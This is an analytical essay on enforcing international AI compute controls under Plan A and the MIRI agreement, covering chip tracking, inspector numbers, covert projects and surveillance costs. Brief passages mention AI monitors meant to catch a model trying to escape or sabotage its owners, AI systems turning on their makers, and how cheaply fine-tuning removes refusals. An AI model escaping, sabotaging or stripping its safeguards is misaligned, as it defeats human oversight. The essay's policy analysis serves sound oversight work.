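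Alexander thinks chip rules look much more like the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, a tranquilliser, and Adderall, a stimulant. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, pharmacies must be secure against theft, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. A month of Xanax still costs about $14. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but few other people notice. There are fewer chip factories than Xanax factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so Alexander expects them to be easier to regulate. He guesses that Plan A would add a few percent to chip prices and move the industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. A chip expert he consulted thought the industry would start from the 20th percentile.

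The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers everyone who may legally make, sell or prescribe controlled drugs, and it also pursues traffickers. About a fifth of its roughly 10,000 employees work on licensing, which registration fees pay for. They oversee about two million registrants, or about a thousand per employee. Most registrants are doctors and other practitioners, but they also include some 70,000 pharmacies and fewer than 2,000 manufacturers and distributors. The other 8,000 or so employees work mainly against the illegal trade, and they are only a small part of the police effort. State and local forces make most of the more than 800,000 drug arrests in the United States each year.

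The DEA has fewer staff overseeing its two million registrants than pursuing traffickers, so the number of regulated parties cannot explain the gap. Registrants have a known address, keep records, and lose their livelihood if they lose their registration, so the DEA can leave most of them alone most of the time. None of this is true of traffickers. About five million Americans use cocaine in a given year, and as long as they keep buying, a new seller will replace each one the police arrest.

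Cocaine is controlled through both paperwork and raids. American law allows its medical use as a local anaesthetic, and hospitals that stock it fill out forms and keep it in locked cupboards, much as they do with other controlled medicines. The raids happen because millions of buyers cannot get it legally. Whether controlling chips would be more like controlling Xanax or cocaine depends on how many people want chips, or uses of chips, that the rules deny them, and on how badly they want them.

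On the legal side, Alexander's analogy holds up well. A thousand or so chip plants and large data centres would be a tiny number of licensees by the DEA's standards. But his comparison is somewhat too reassuring, because licensed companies can do great damage when the regulator has few staff. Distributors once shipped about nine million opioid painkillers in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. Licensing did not create a panopticon there, but it also failed to stop the shipments, even though the distributors were registered and were supposed to report suspicious orders.

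Illegal demand for chips already supports a trade worth billions of dollars. Much of it exists because export controls keep Chinese firms from buying chips that their American rivals can buy. Plan A would leave Chinese companies a legal supply, which should shrink the black market. The MIRI agreement would probably enlarge it, since its ban on large training runs would cover firms that now do them legally. The buyers would still be far fewer than cocaine users, and each would need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Catching them would take investigators and intelligence officers rather than street patrols. Some of the buyers might be governments, though, which police cannot arrest.

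Some of Alexander's readers worried about home computers. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten feared losing a powerful desktop, and another predicted that chipmakers would design products just below any legal threshold, so officials would keep extending the rules to more hardware. Alexander replied that the threshold is far above ordinary hardware today. An H100 costs about $40,000, and Plan A estimates that a frontier training run on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If consumer hardware production were on course to double, the plan would tax or cap it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

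A tax would fall on manufacturers, so officials would not need to license households. Redesigned chips would put the restriction inside the machine, which the first commenter objected to. If neither worked, there would be billions of regulated parties, and the staff ratios of pharmacies and data centres would be irrelevant.

### The plutonium debate

People had much the same argument about plutonium in the 1970s. The American nuclear industry expected to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and burn it again, which would have meant moving tonnes of it each year between reprocessing plants, fuel factories and reactors. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb. The lawyer Russell Ayres warned in "Policing Plutonium", a 1975 article in the *Harvard Civil Rights–Civil Liberties Law Review*, that protecting these shipments would erode civil liberties.

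Ayres argued that because stealing even a small amount of plutonium could be catastrophic, the authorities would want to prevent theft and not merely punish it. They would vet workers, recruit informers, tap telephones and watch people who seemed likely to steal, possibly including peaceful opponents of nuclear power. Pressure to loosen the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive would grow with the quantity of plutonium. If someone did steal enough for a bomb, hardly anyone would insist on ordinary search warrants while the police looked for it.

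The political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ayres's warning in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which separated two claims that people often confuse. The stronger claim is that a technology cannot work without a particular kind of authority. His clearest example is the atomic bomb, which a society needs a strict chain of command to control. The weaker claim is that a technology fits some political arrangements better than others, as advocates of solar power said of solar energy and democracy. Plutonium worried Winner because the extra authority might come later, when a society had already committed itself to the fuel and the authority seemed a practical necessity.

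The United States never tested this. President Ford turned against commercial reprocessing in 1976, two years after India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but companies did not return to reprocessing because fresh uranium was cheap. Concern about proliferation and the low price of uranium did more to end commercial reprocessing than concern about civil liberties. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote reprocessing again, so the question may return.

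Britain and France built plutonium industries, and their experience partly tests Ayres's warning. A British law of 1976 let the Atomic Energy Authority's constables carry guns and pursue thieves off site. Their successor, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, has about 1,500 officers. Britain stopped reprocessing in 2022 with about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium in store. French convoys carry plutonium under armed escort from the reprocessing plant in Normandy to a fuel factory in the south. The burden of this security has fallen mostly on nuclear workers, who must accept vetting, and on the land around a few sites. Ayres's worst case has not come up, since no theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium has come to light. The British and French record is therefore good evidence about routine protection but weak evidence about how a government would behave in an emergency.

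The routine half of that record applies fairly well to large data centres, which are also few and have identifiable staff. A thief would likewise need to take a great many chips before the loss became dangerous. But chips are harder to trace than nuclear material, because they emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that uranium enrichment is an industrial process far removed from anything consumers own, while AI chips are optimised versions of hardware that billions of people already use.

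The closest match to stolen plutonium may be a stolen model, which a thief can copy without removing the original. If a government believed a dangerous model had been stolen, the pressure Ayres described could fall on anyone with enough computers to run it. Governments would also find it harder to give up AI compute than the United States found it to give up plutonium fuel in the 1970s. Utilities could switch to uranium, which did the same job and was cheaper, but AI developers have no cheaper substitute for compute.

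## Finding hidden chips when smaller clusters become dangerous

The smallest cluster worth worrying about shrinks every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A compute regulator would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, whereas the IAEA has used the same figure for decades, eight kilograms, for the plutonium a first bomb might take. Inspectors can respond at declared sites by visiting more of them, but the search for undeclared chips is much harder to expand. The fear that chip control leads to a police state comes largely from that search.

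### The police-state argument

In a 2023 debate over whether to pause AI development, two opponents of a pause argued that a long one would end in tyranny. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep cutting the cost of training a model of any given ability.
2. A government that wants to keep that ability out of reach must therefore keep lowering its compute threshold.
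3. Each time it does so, more people own enough chips to break the rule, so officials have to watch more places.
4. Governments could slow this by stopping progress in algorithms, but small teams make much of that progress and publish it, so officials would have to police what researchers write and say.
5. A country that stayed outside the ban could become enormously rich, so the ban would need a world authority able to coerce the unwilling.
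6. A ban that lasts for several decades therefore needs a global police state.

There was already good evidence for the first step. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and the compute needed for a given performance at computer vision had been halving about every nine months. If governments made chips eleven times as expensive, falling prices alone would undo the increase in seven to ten years. One estimate of how much computing a human brain does implies that about 10²⁴ FLOP could train human-level AI, given algorithms as good as the brain's. That much compute cost around $1 million in 2023. The MIRI agreement also caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, so on this estimate even the largest run it permits would eventually be enough to train human-level AI.

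The critics compared countries outside a pause to tax havens. Governments share an interest in a minimum tax on capital, but havens survive because each one profits from undercutting the rest, and the profit from advanced AI would be far greater. The critics also expected that a realistic pause would not restrict chip research. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Countries inside the pause would then be tempted to attack those outside it.

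The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined how an oversight body with unlimited reach might fully enforce controls on a cheap and catastrophic technology. In his scenario, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officials review anything suspicious around the clock.

The argument concerns a pause of several decades, and the critic who developed it most fully was undecided about a short one. They accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the case for expecting a catastrophe was too abstract to justify building a police state. The steps about thresholds and places to watch can be checked against numbers, while those about outsiders and researchers' speech are political judgements.

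### What a search can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails before the other parts of compute control. Monitoring declared chips remains more workable because inspectors watch each chip individually and, in the worst case, an operator can cut the power to a whole building. Controlling new chips also remains workable for now because nobody can secretly build a factory that can make frontier AI chips. Both jobs cost more as the number of owners grows, but neither becomes impossible at any particular cluster size.

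Investigators can start a search for hidden chips from sales records or from buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to smaller known firms or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

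Knowing who owns a chip is not the same as knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for the largest sites and used public sources. A government that could demand sales records from Nvidia and addresses from its customers should do much better.

Cooling equipment is the main sign that a building contains a large cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but draws about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing this heat takes large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with many of them stands out on a satellite image. A cluster of 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 fits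 in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of US commercial buildings have.

Electricity records have the same problem. A site that draws 10 MW continuously is an unusual customer, but one that draws 0.1 MW looks like any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence for that number is thin. It comes mostly from one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below, but there were only four below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A method that found half of all such sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might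 start to fail anywhere in that range, which corresponds to clusters of about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the published ones.

These limits assume that nobody is hiding chips, and searchers would miss more if a determined state were concealing them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, however, estimates that governments could probably find every relevant site as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips, mostly because each chip uses about as much power as an American home.

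Most of the people doing this searching would not be inspectors. Satellites can photograph another country without its consent, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires its utilities' cooperation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. An inspectorate that relied on these agencies could stay officially small, while the agencies had a much wider reach and faced much less public scrutiny.

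If controls keep new chips from reaching hidden sites, inspectors in principle need to search only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began. But each time the threshold falls, owners of small clusters that were previously exempt must declare them, and inspectors must search for any that go undeclared.

### How quickly the search grows

It is very uncertain how quickly smaller clusters will become dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

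Suppose that training a particular dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that the length of the run stays the same. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time until a cluster of size c is enough is

t = ln(100,000 / c) ÷ ln(r)

A cluster of 10,000 chips would be enough after 2.1 years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. Clusters of that size are already at the edge of reliable detection. The table continues the calculation and adds the number of data centres of each size or larger, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from a 2023 industry survey. The staff figures use the same assumptions as for declared sites (four people for five days per visit, 150 field days a year, and five people for each post staffed day and night).

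| Cluster that is enough (H100-equivalents) | Years at 3× a year | Years at 60× a year | Data centres this large | Inspectors to visit each once a year | Staff for one permanent post at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10 MW) | 2.1 | 0.6 | 335–1,325 | 45–177 | 1,700–6,600 |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | 4.2 | 1.1 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 177–4,000 | 6,600–150,000 |
| 100 (0.1 MW) | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10,000–30,000 | 1,300–4,000 | 50,000–150,000 |

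The counts cover all data centres, but only some of them hold AI chips. Owners could also move their chips into fewer buildings, as the MIRI agreement would require. But the industry has grown a lot since 2023. The table is therefore a guide to how fast the work would grow, not a forecast of its size.

Even 4,000 inspectors would be a modest agency by national standards, well below the DEA's 10,000 employees. On these figures, visiting every labelled data centre once a year would not take a police state, even after the threshold had fallen a thousandfold. But a hidden cluster of 100 chips could be in a building that nobody has labelled a data centre. Inspecting a million ordinary commercial buildings once a year would take about 133,000 inspectors on the same assumptions. If two people each spent only half a day at each building, it would still take about 6,700. The inspectors would also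 need the power to enter a million premises whose owners had given no grounds for suspicion.

A sensible inspectorate would follow tips, purchase records and unusual electricity bills, and visit only the addresses they pointed to, rather than go door to door. If they pointed to 1% of the million buildings, fully inspecting those 10,000 would take about 1,300 people. The burden on everyone else would come from the collection of records, which would cover all million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that small sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might report them.

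The threshold could fall suddenly as well as gradually. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can then run on a cluster of only a few. If a dangerous model leaked, the size of cluster that matters would drop at once from one that fills a warehouse to one that fits in a cupboard, even without any progress in algorithms. Barnett therefore thinks a workable regime has to prevent anyone from training such models.

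The dates in the table also depend on how much compute the first catastrophically dangerous model would take, which nobody knows. Barnett thinks today's models are not catastrophically dangerous. If the first dangerous one would take 100 times as much compute as today's largest runs, every date would come 4.2 years later at the slow rate or 1.1 years later at the fast one. That delay would be welcome, but smaller clusters would still become dangerous over time.

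### Thresholds in current proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a compute threshold. Besides the MIRI agreement, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. Their bans on training start at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Three of the four also set a cluster size above which owners need a licence or are monitored. In the table, 10¹⁷ operations a second counts as about 100 H100-equivalents.

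| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors training above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Time for a cluster at that limit to break the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 | 2 years |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | n/a |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 | About 320 years |
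| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 | About 32 years |

All three cluster limits are far below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites can reliably detect a cluster. An agency could enforce them against owners who declare their chips, but it would have to rely on sales records and informants to catch the rest. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose outright caps on cluster size of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. Searchers would have a reasonable chance of finding a cluster that exceeded either cap, at least if it wasn't well hidden.

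The last column assumes that algorithms don't improve, which makes the looser proposals look safer than they are. At the slow rate of progress, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in 6.3 years. A cluster of 100 H100s could then reach it in about four months instead of 320 years. At the fast rate, the same drop would take under two years. Much of the difference between the MIRI agreement and the others is therefore timing. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have to drop to the MIRI ceiling within about two to six years to keep the same capability out of reach.

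A fixed threshold also creates more work over time, because developers keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed ten times that threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a low scenario of 61 and a high scenario of 528 for 2030.

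Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many more models or raise the threshold over time, while Barnett argues that they must lower it. The two recommendations suit different purposes. A regulator that wants to examine the most advanced models of the day can raise its threshold with the frontier and keep its staff small. A regulator that wants to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands has to lower its threshold, and its work will grow every year because more models will pass any given threshold and the threshold itself will be falling.

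### Plan A's estimates of what would stay hidden

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and customer records would lead to most of the others. Plan A assumes that each side will hide as much as it can and use the remaining 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI possible.

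The AI Futures Project assumes that China began diverting chips competently a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the deal competently. Under those assumptions, it gives an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reader quoted these figures in the discussion of the project's *Plan A* post on further research, and a project member replied that the median did not yet account for the chance of later detection.

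These percentages are shares of the world's compute, and China has only a small part of that. If it still had roughly the 5% that Epoch AI measured at the end of 2025, hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding more than a quarter of its own. The Astral Codex Ten post takes the estimate to mean that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, a stronger claim that doesn't follow from a worldwide figure.

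A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be very large relative to any of the proposed thresholds. Running together, the chips could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes and 10²⁷ in about eight days. Plan A would therefore do little to stop a secret project from carrying out a large training run, and relies instead on the project's research being slow.

A secret project would advance more slowly than the legal ones because AI research needs compute for experiments, and it would have far less. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing advance in which AI systems improve AI) about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If that relationship held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would go about 36 times slower, or 12 to 64 times at the ends of the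 interval. A four-month explosion would then take about 12 years, with a range of 4 to 21. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade.

Leaks of better algorithms would shorten this. Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research, so a secret project could read it. One of the plan's designers replied in the same discussion that the plan deliberately gets most of its progress from larger training runs, which a secret project cannot copy, and heavily restricts progress in algorithms. That makes sense, but the estimate for hidden chips then depends on the limits on research working.

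It is hard to put a single probability on a covert project's success. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog called a figure of 10% for the covert-project scenario much too low, because China would gain from slowing American progress whether or not its secret project worked. That is a reason to expect an attempt, but it has little bearing on whether the attempt would succeed. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. He also gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, but that figure covers every route to disaster, including AI systems that turn on their makers. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

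Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a danger that the figures for hidden chips don't cover. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough declared compute and good enough software to start an intelligence explosion. A single project that did so secretly could reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of this would tempt others to go first. This is compatible with Plan A's estimate of a decade, which applies to the small share of chips outside known buildings, while the estimate of a week applies to large projects that break the rules inside them. But finding 98.5% of the chips is only useful if inspectors can tell what those chips are doing.

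The AI Futures Project would like to speed up work on reliable lie detectors, among other tools, to deal with secret AI projects. An inspector who could ask officials whether they were hiding chips, and trust the answer, would have much less need to search buildings. But this would extend the oversight body's reach from machines to what people know. The AI Futures Project favours the technology only if developers build it openly, so that no single government or company can capture it.

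### Phones and home computers

The police-state argument is most alarming when applied to machines that ordinary people own. Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the share is that high because small devices have little memory and exchange data slowly, so each adds much less than its raw speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and its participants used proper AI chips in several locations. Alexander thinks a government might just about manage to enlist so many devices, but not in secret.

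The estimate assumes today's algorithms and stock of devices. Alexander expects device production to reach twice its current level only in the mid-2030s, unless AI causes an economic explosion. Better algorithms could matter more. If the compute needed to match today's frontier models fell by a factor of three each year, the share of devices needed would drop from 5–10% to 0.05–0.1% in about four years. That would be four to eight million devices, assuming the world has about eight billion phones and computers. A large company or a government could plausibly control this many. It would still have to solve the communication problem, which does not get easier at the same rate, and by then the model would be four years behind the frontier.

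Plan A's remedy, redesigning consumer chips, would have to start well before such a network became practical, because people keep old devices for years. Alexander's claim that nobody would need a licence for a laptop is therefore reasonable only while the chips people already own are too weak to matter.

### Ways to avoid the police state

Some defenders of a long pause reject the conclusion and point to technologies that ordinary regulation has held back. American utilities did not start building any new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2013, largely because regulation and rising costs made them uneconomic, and this did not require monitoring engineers' conversations. Many countries ban human cloning. Research tends to cluster in a few cities, and a cluster destroyed by regulation often does not reappear elsewhere. If AI work became illegal or unprofitable, much of the talent and money would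 probably leave, and algorithms would improve more slowly.

This is a good reply to the claim that governments cannot slow research without a police state. If a ban cut the rate of algorithmic progress to a tenth (on a logarithmic scale), the thousandfold fall in the table would take 63 years at the slow rate and 17 at the fast one. The historical cases are weaker evidence about secret state projects. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but kept developing them. Nuclear power stations also never become small enough to fit in a container, and the reward for building one secretly is fairly modest.

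Barnett accepts most of the police-state argument's technical steps but draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should act early. Control through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, perhaps when a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, but nobody can say in advance when. Barnett considers lost control over existing hardware difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since governments cannot make researchers forget what they have published. Acting early would keep the option of restraint open with fairly little sacrifice. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues for acting early and warns that later plans would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

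Barnett's fallback measures could quickly become more intrusive. If developers learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would affect only their owners, or lower the permitted size, which would affect more owners. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or have intelligence agencies uncover the networks. These last two measures would involve watching the communications of people who own no AI chips.

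Another option is to stop relying on control before it becomes so intrusive. Plan A's designers expect the deal to break down eventually, and they want to use the time it buys to make AI safe. Astral Codex Ten's post on the plan argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, the two governments could no longer make a deal that works without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. If a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents counts as academic-grade, it could train a model that needs 100,000 today in 6.3 years at the table's slow rate. Plan A schedules superintelligence for 2040, so it depends on slowing algorithmic progress to well below that rate, or on danger beginning far above today's frontier.

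Governments could also restrict the supply of chips. In the discussion of *AI 2040* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor to the scenario argued that AI Futures Project should have relied mainly on heavy compute limits and let algorithms keep improving slowly, and guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The project concedes that this approach would be easier to enforce. There would be fewer chips to hide and search for, and experiments would slow down along with training runs. However, everyone who uses AI for ordinary purposes would pay more because of the smaller supply.

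## Controlling the use of models and AI research

Limits on chips and training runs don't control models that already exist. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, an oversight body has to control who runs it, which means overseeing many people besides the owners of large data centres. Compute limits also leave researchers free to find ways of doing more with fewer chips, so the detailed proposals try to slow research too. Neither controlling models nor slowing research needs a large staff compared with chip inspection, but both greatly increase the number of people under observation.

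### Why use is harder to control than training

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controlling its use means monitoring many more places. If a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips in a handful of buildings, those chips could be split into 12,500 eight-chip servers, each able to run the model in a different place. An eight-H100 server is under the MIRI agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters, so it could run in an office without being monitored.

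Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve this, because nobody knows how to prove a deletion to a rival state. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, since developers spread a model over many chips and save snapshots as they go. Even tamper-proof logs would not rule out that somebody had extracted a copy by measuring the hardware's physical signals, which the developer would be best placed to do. At a minimum, Barnett would monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for leaks, while accepting that a copy may have got out before monitoring began. This monitoring would have no obvious end date.

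Barnett's broad definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" system covers a model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. A model that was good at AI research but otherwise harmless would therefore qualify. The MIRI agreement tries to set its training limits low enough that nobody builds such a model, and it leaves people free to use existing models. Ordinary users can therefore keep their privacy under the treaty only if existing models are safe enough to leave unmonitored.

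### Who comes under observation

The body would first need to oversee cloud customers, because developers can rent chips instead of owning them. The MIRI agreement requires prior approval for training runs starting at 10²² FLOP, which is about 2,800 hours of work for one H100 at full speed. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour, such a run would cost $7,000, or $14,000 if the chips ran at half speed. Many university groups and small companies can spend that much. A run at the agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost a hundred times more, so a body that only enforced the ban above that limit would deal with far fewer customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a milder rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models.

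If the body needs to stop people from running a particular model, it would also have to oversee the owners of small clusters. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres. If the same share applies to the roughly 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, 200,000 chips are elsewhere, enough for 25,000 eight-chip servers. Even if each server had a different owner, an inspectorate could cope with them all if it knew who they were. It could not cope with the owners of gaming computers, who would matter if the dangerous model were small enough to run on one.

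Users are a much larger group. Barnett describes two ways to control inference in a data centre. Inspectors can look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or they can check that the chips run only approved models. Checking the models is much less intrusive because it doesn't require examining what people ask, but it works only if the approved models are safe no matter who uses them.

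Checking what people ask AI models might take surprisingly few officials. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If software flagged one prompt in 100,000 and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 950 people working 1,600 hours a year. If the software flagged one in 1,000, it would take about 95,000. The number of staff therefore depends almost entirely on the software's error rate, but either way the monitoring would cover everyone who uses the service.

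Researchers are the smallest group, and the one whose conversations and ideas the rules would reach most directly.

### Plan A's rules on use

Plan A would put taps on the network cables in data centres that both governments can inspect, so that inspectors could check that chips were answering queries with an approved model and not secretly training a new one. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems from other companies and countries would also watch everything the most capable models did and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. This is meant to catch a model that tries to escape or sabotage its owners. But a monitor following what a model is doing would almost inevitably learn a good deal about what its user wanted.

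The plan's designers say they want customers to have privacy. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says companies should publish basically everything about how they train models, but people talking to ChatGPT should have privacy. The main protection is "zero data retention", a policy under which a company keeps no record of a customer's prompts or the model's answers.

The LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes worldwide caps on compute at different levels of privacy. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with no records kept. Up to 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means that companies would keep a random share of the records. Up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. If every tier were full, about one-millionth of the compute would be fully private and 99.9% would have no protection.

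The middle tier could cover nearly all of today's inference if the average chip were about as fast as an H100, because its cap is about five times the number of frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted. But if the stock of chips kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would pass the cap in about eighteen months, and Plan A is unlikely to start that soon. By the early 2030s, most AI use would probably fall in the unprotected tier.

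Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten says the ban would start in 2030 and that nobody would search people's computers for older models. Enforcement would target the few companies able to train a competitive model, so the ban would need very little extra staff.

The argument for the ban on publishing models is that their safeguards don't last. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* points out that training a finished model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less compute than training a new model without refusals. The plan would instead make companies publish their research, so that anyone with enough compute could build an equivalent model. Under the plan, its designers expect about ten companies, in three to six countries, to each have at least a quarter of the leading company's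 compute by 2035. They also argue that outsiders can audit training code and data more easily than weights. A commenter on the response disagreed, arguing that more of today's techniques for examining a model work from the weights alone.

Scott Alexander defends the ban partly by arguing that it might do little harm. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that spent $10 billion on a model in 2030 might not want to give it away. This argument is plausible for the largest models but weaker for the smaller ones, which matter most to someone who wants to run a model privately on modest hardware.

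### The surveillance objection

The critique mainly objects that physical access to all this traffic would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost anything people do with AI. Plan A's designers expect most of the economy to run on AI, so this would eventually include business strategy, engineering and political campaigning. Without new open-weight models, people who wanted a current model would have no unmonitored way to get one. The critique compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

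It also argues that nothing enforces the promise of privacy. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from abandoning the chip deal, but none to make either country honour zero data retention, so a government could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan.

One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, the project's names for courses that gain at most a few months' delay. Under Plan A, more companies and countries would be at the frontier and the public could see how companies train their models, which should make abuse harder. In the author's view, only Plan S, a full shutdown, could plausibly be less frightening. The author agreed that governments could start with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but said the same was true of the other plans. The author also said that Plan A would still work without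 the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of inference under zero retention.

Another commenter thought this overlooked the incentives. Any plan for distributing power has an otherwise identical version that leaves the power with whoever carries it out. A group of governments and companies strong enough to adopt the first plan would always do better by adopting the second.

The response to Krier makes the related defence that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would spread this ability to foreign governments and the public. This defence has some merit. OpenAI already reviews worrying conversations, and Astral Codex Ten recounts how about a dozen of the company's staff debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. The government also wants more access. Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic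 Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, cites the Pentagon's recent demand that Anthropic make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans.

But the same episode also counts against the defence, because the Pentagon had to make a demand, which a company could resist and the public could hear about. A commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* made the same point about the president's existing powers, which take political capital to use and may fail in court. A permanent tap would remove many of these obstacles. It would also put a foreign government's equipment on the cables that carry Americans' conversations, since the deal depends on each country checking the other.

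The author's reply therefore helps someone choose between Plan A and a race, but it does little to show whether Plan A needs this much access. Its concession is the most useful part, because if the plan would work with far more private inference and without the open-weight ban, its designers should probably change both rules. Each currently pushes people towards machines that governments can read. Looser rules would carry some risk, since a covert project or a terrorist could also use the private capacity.

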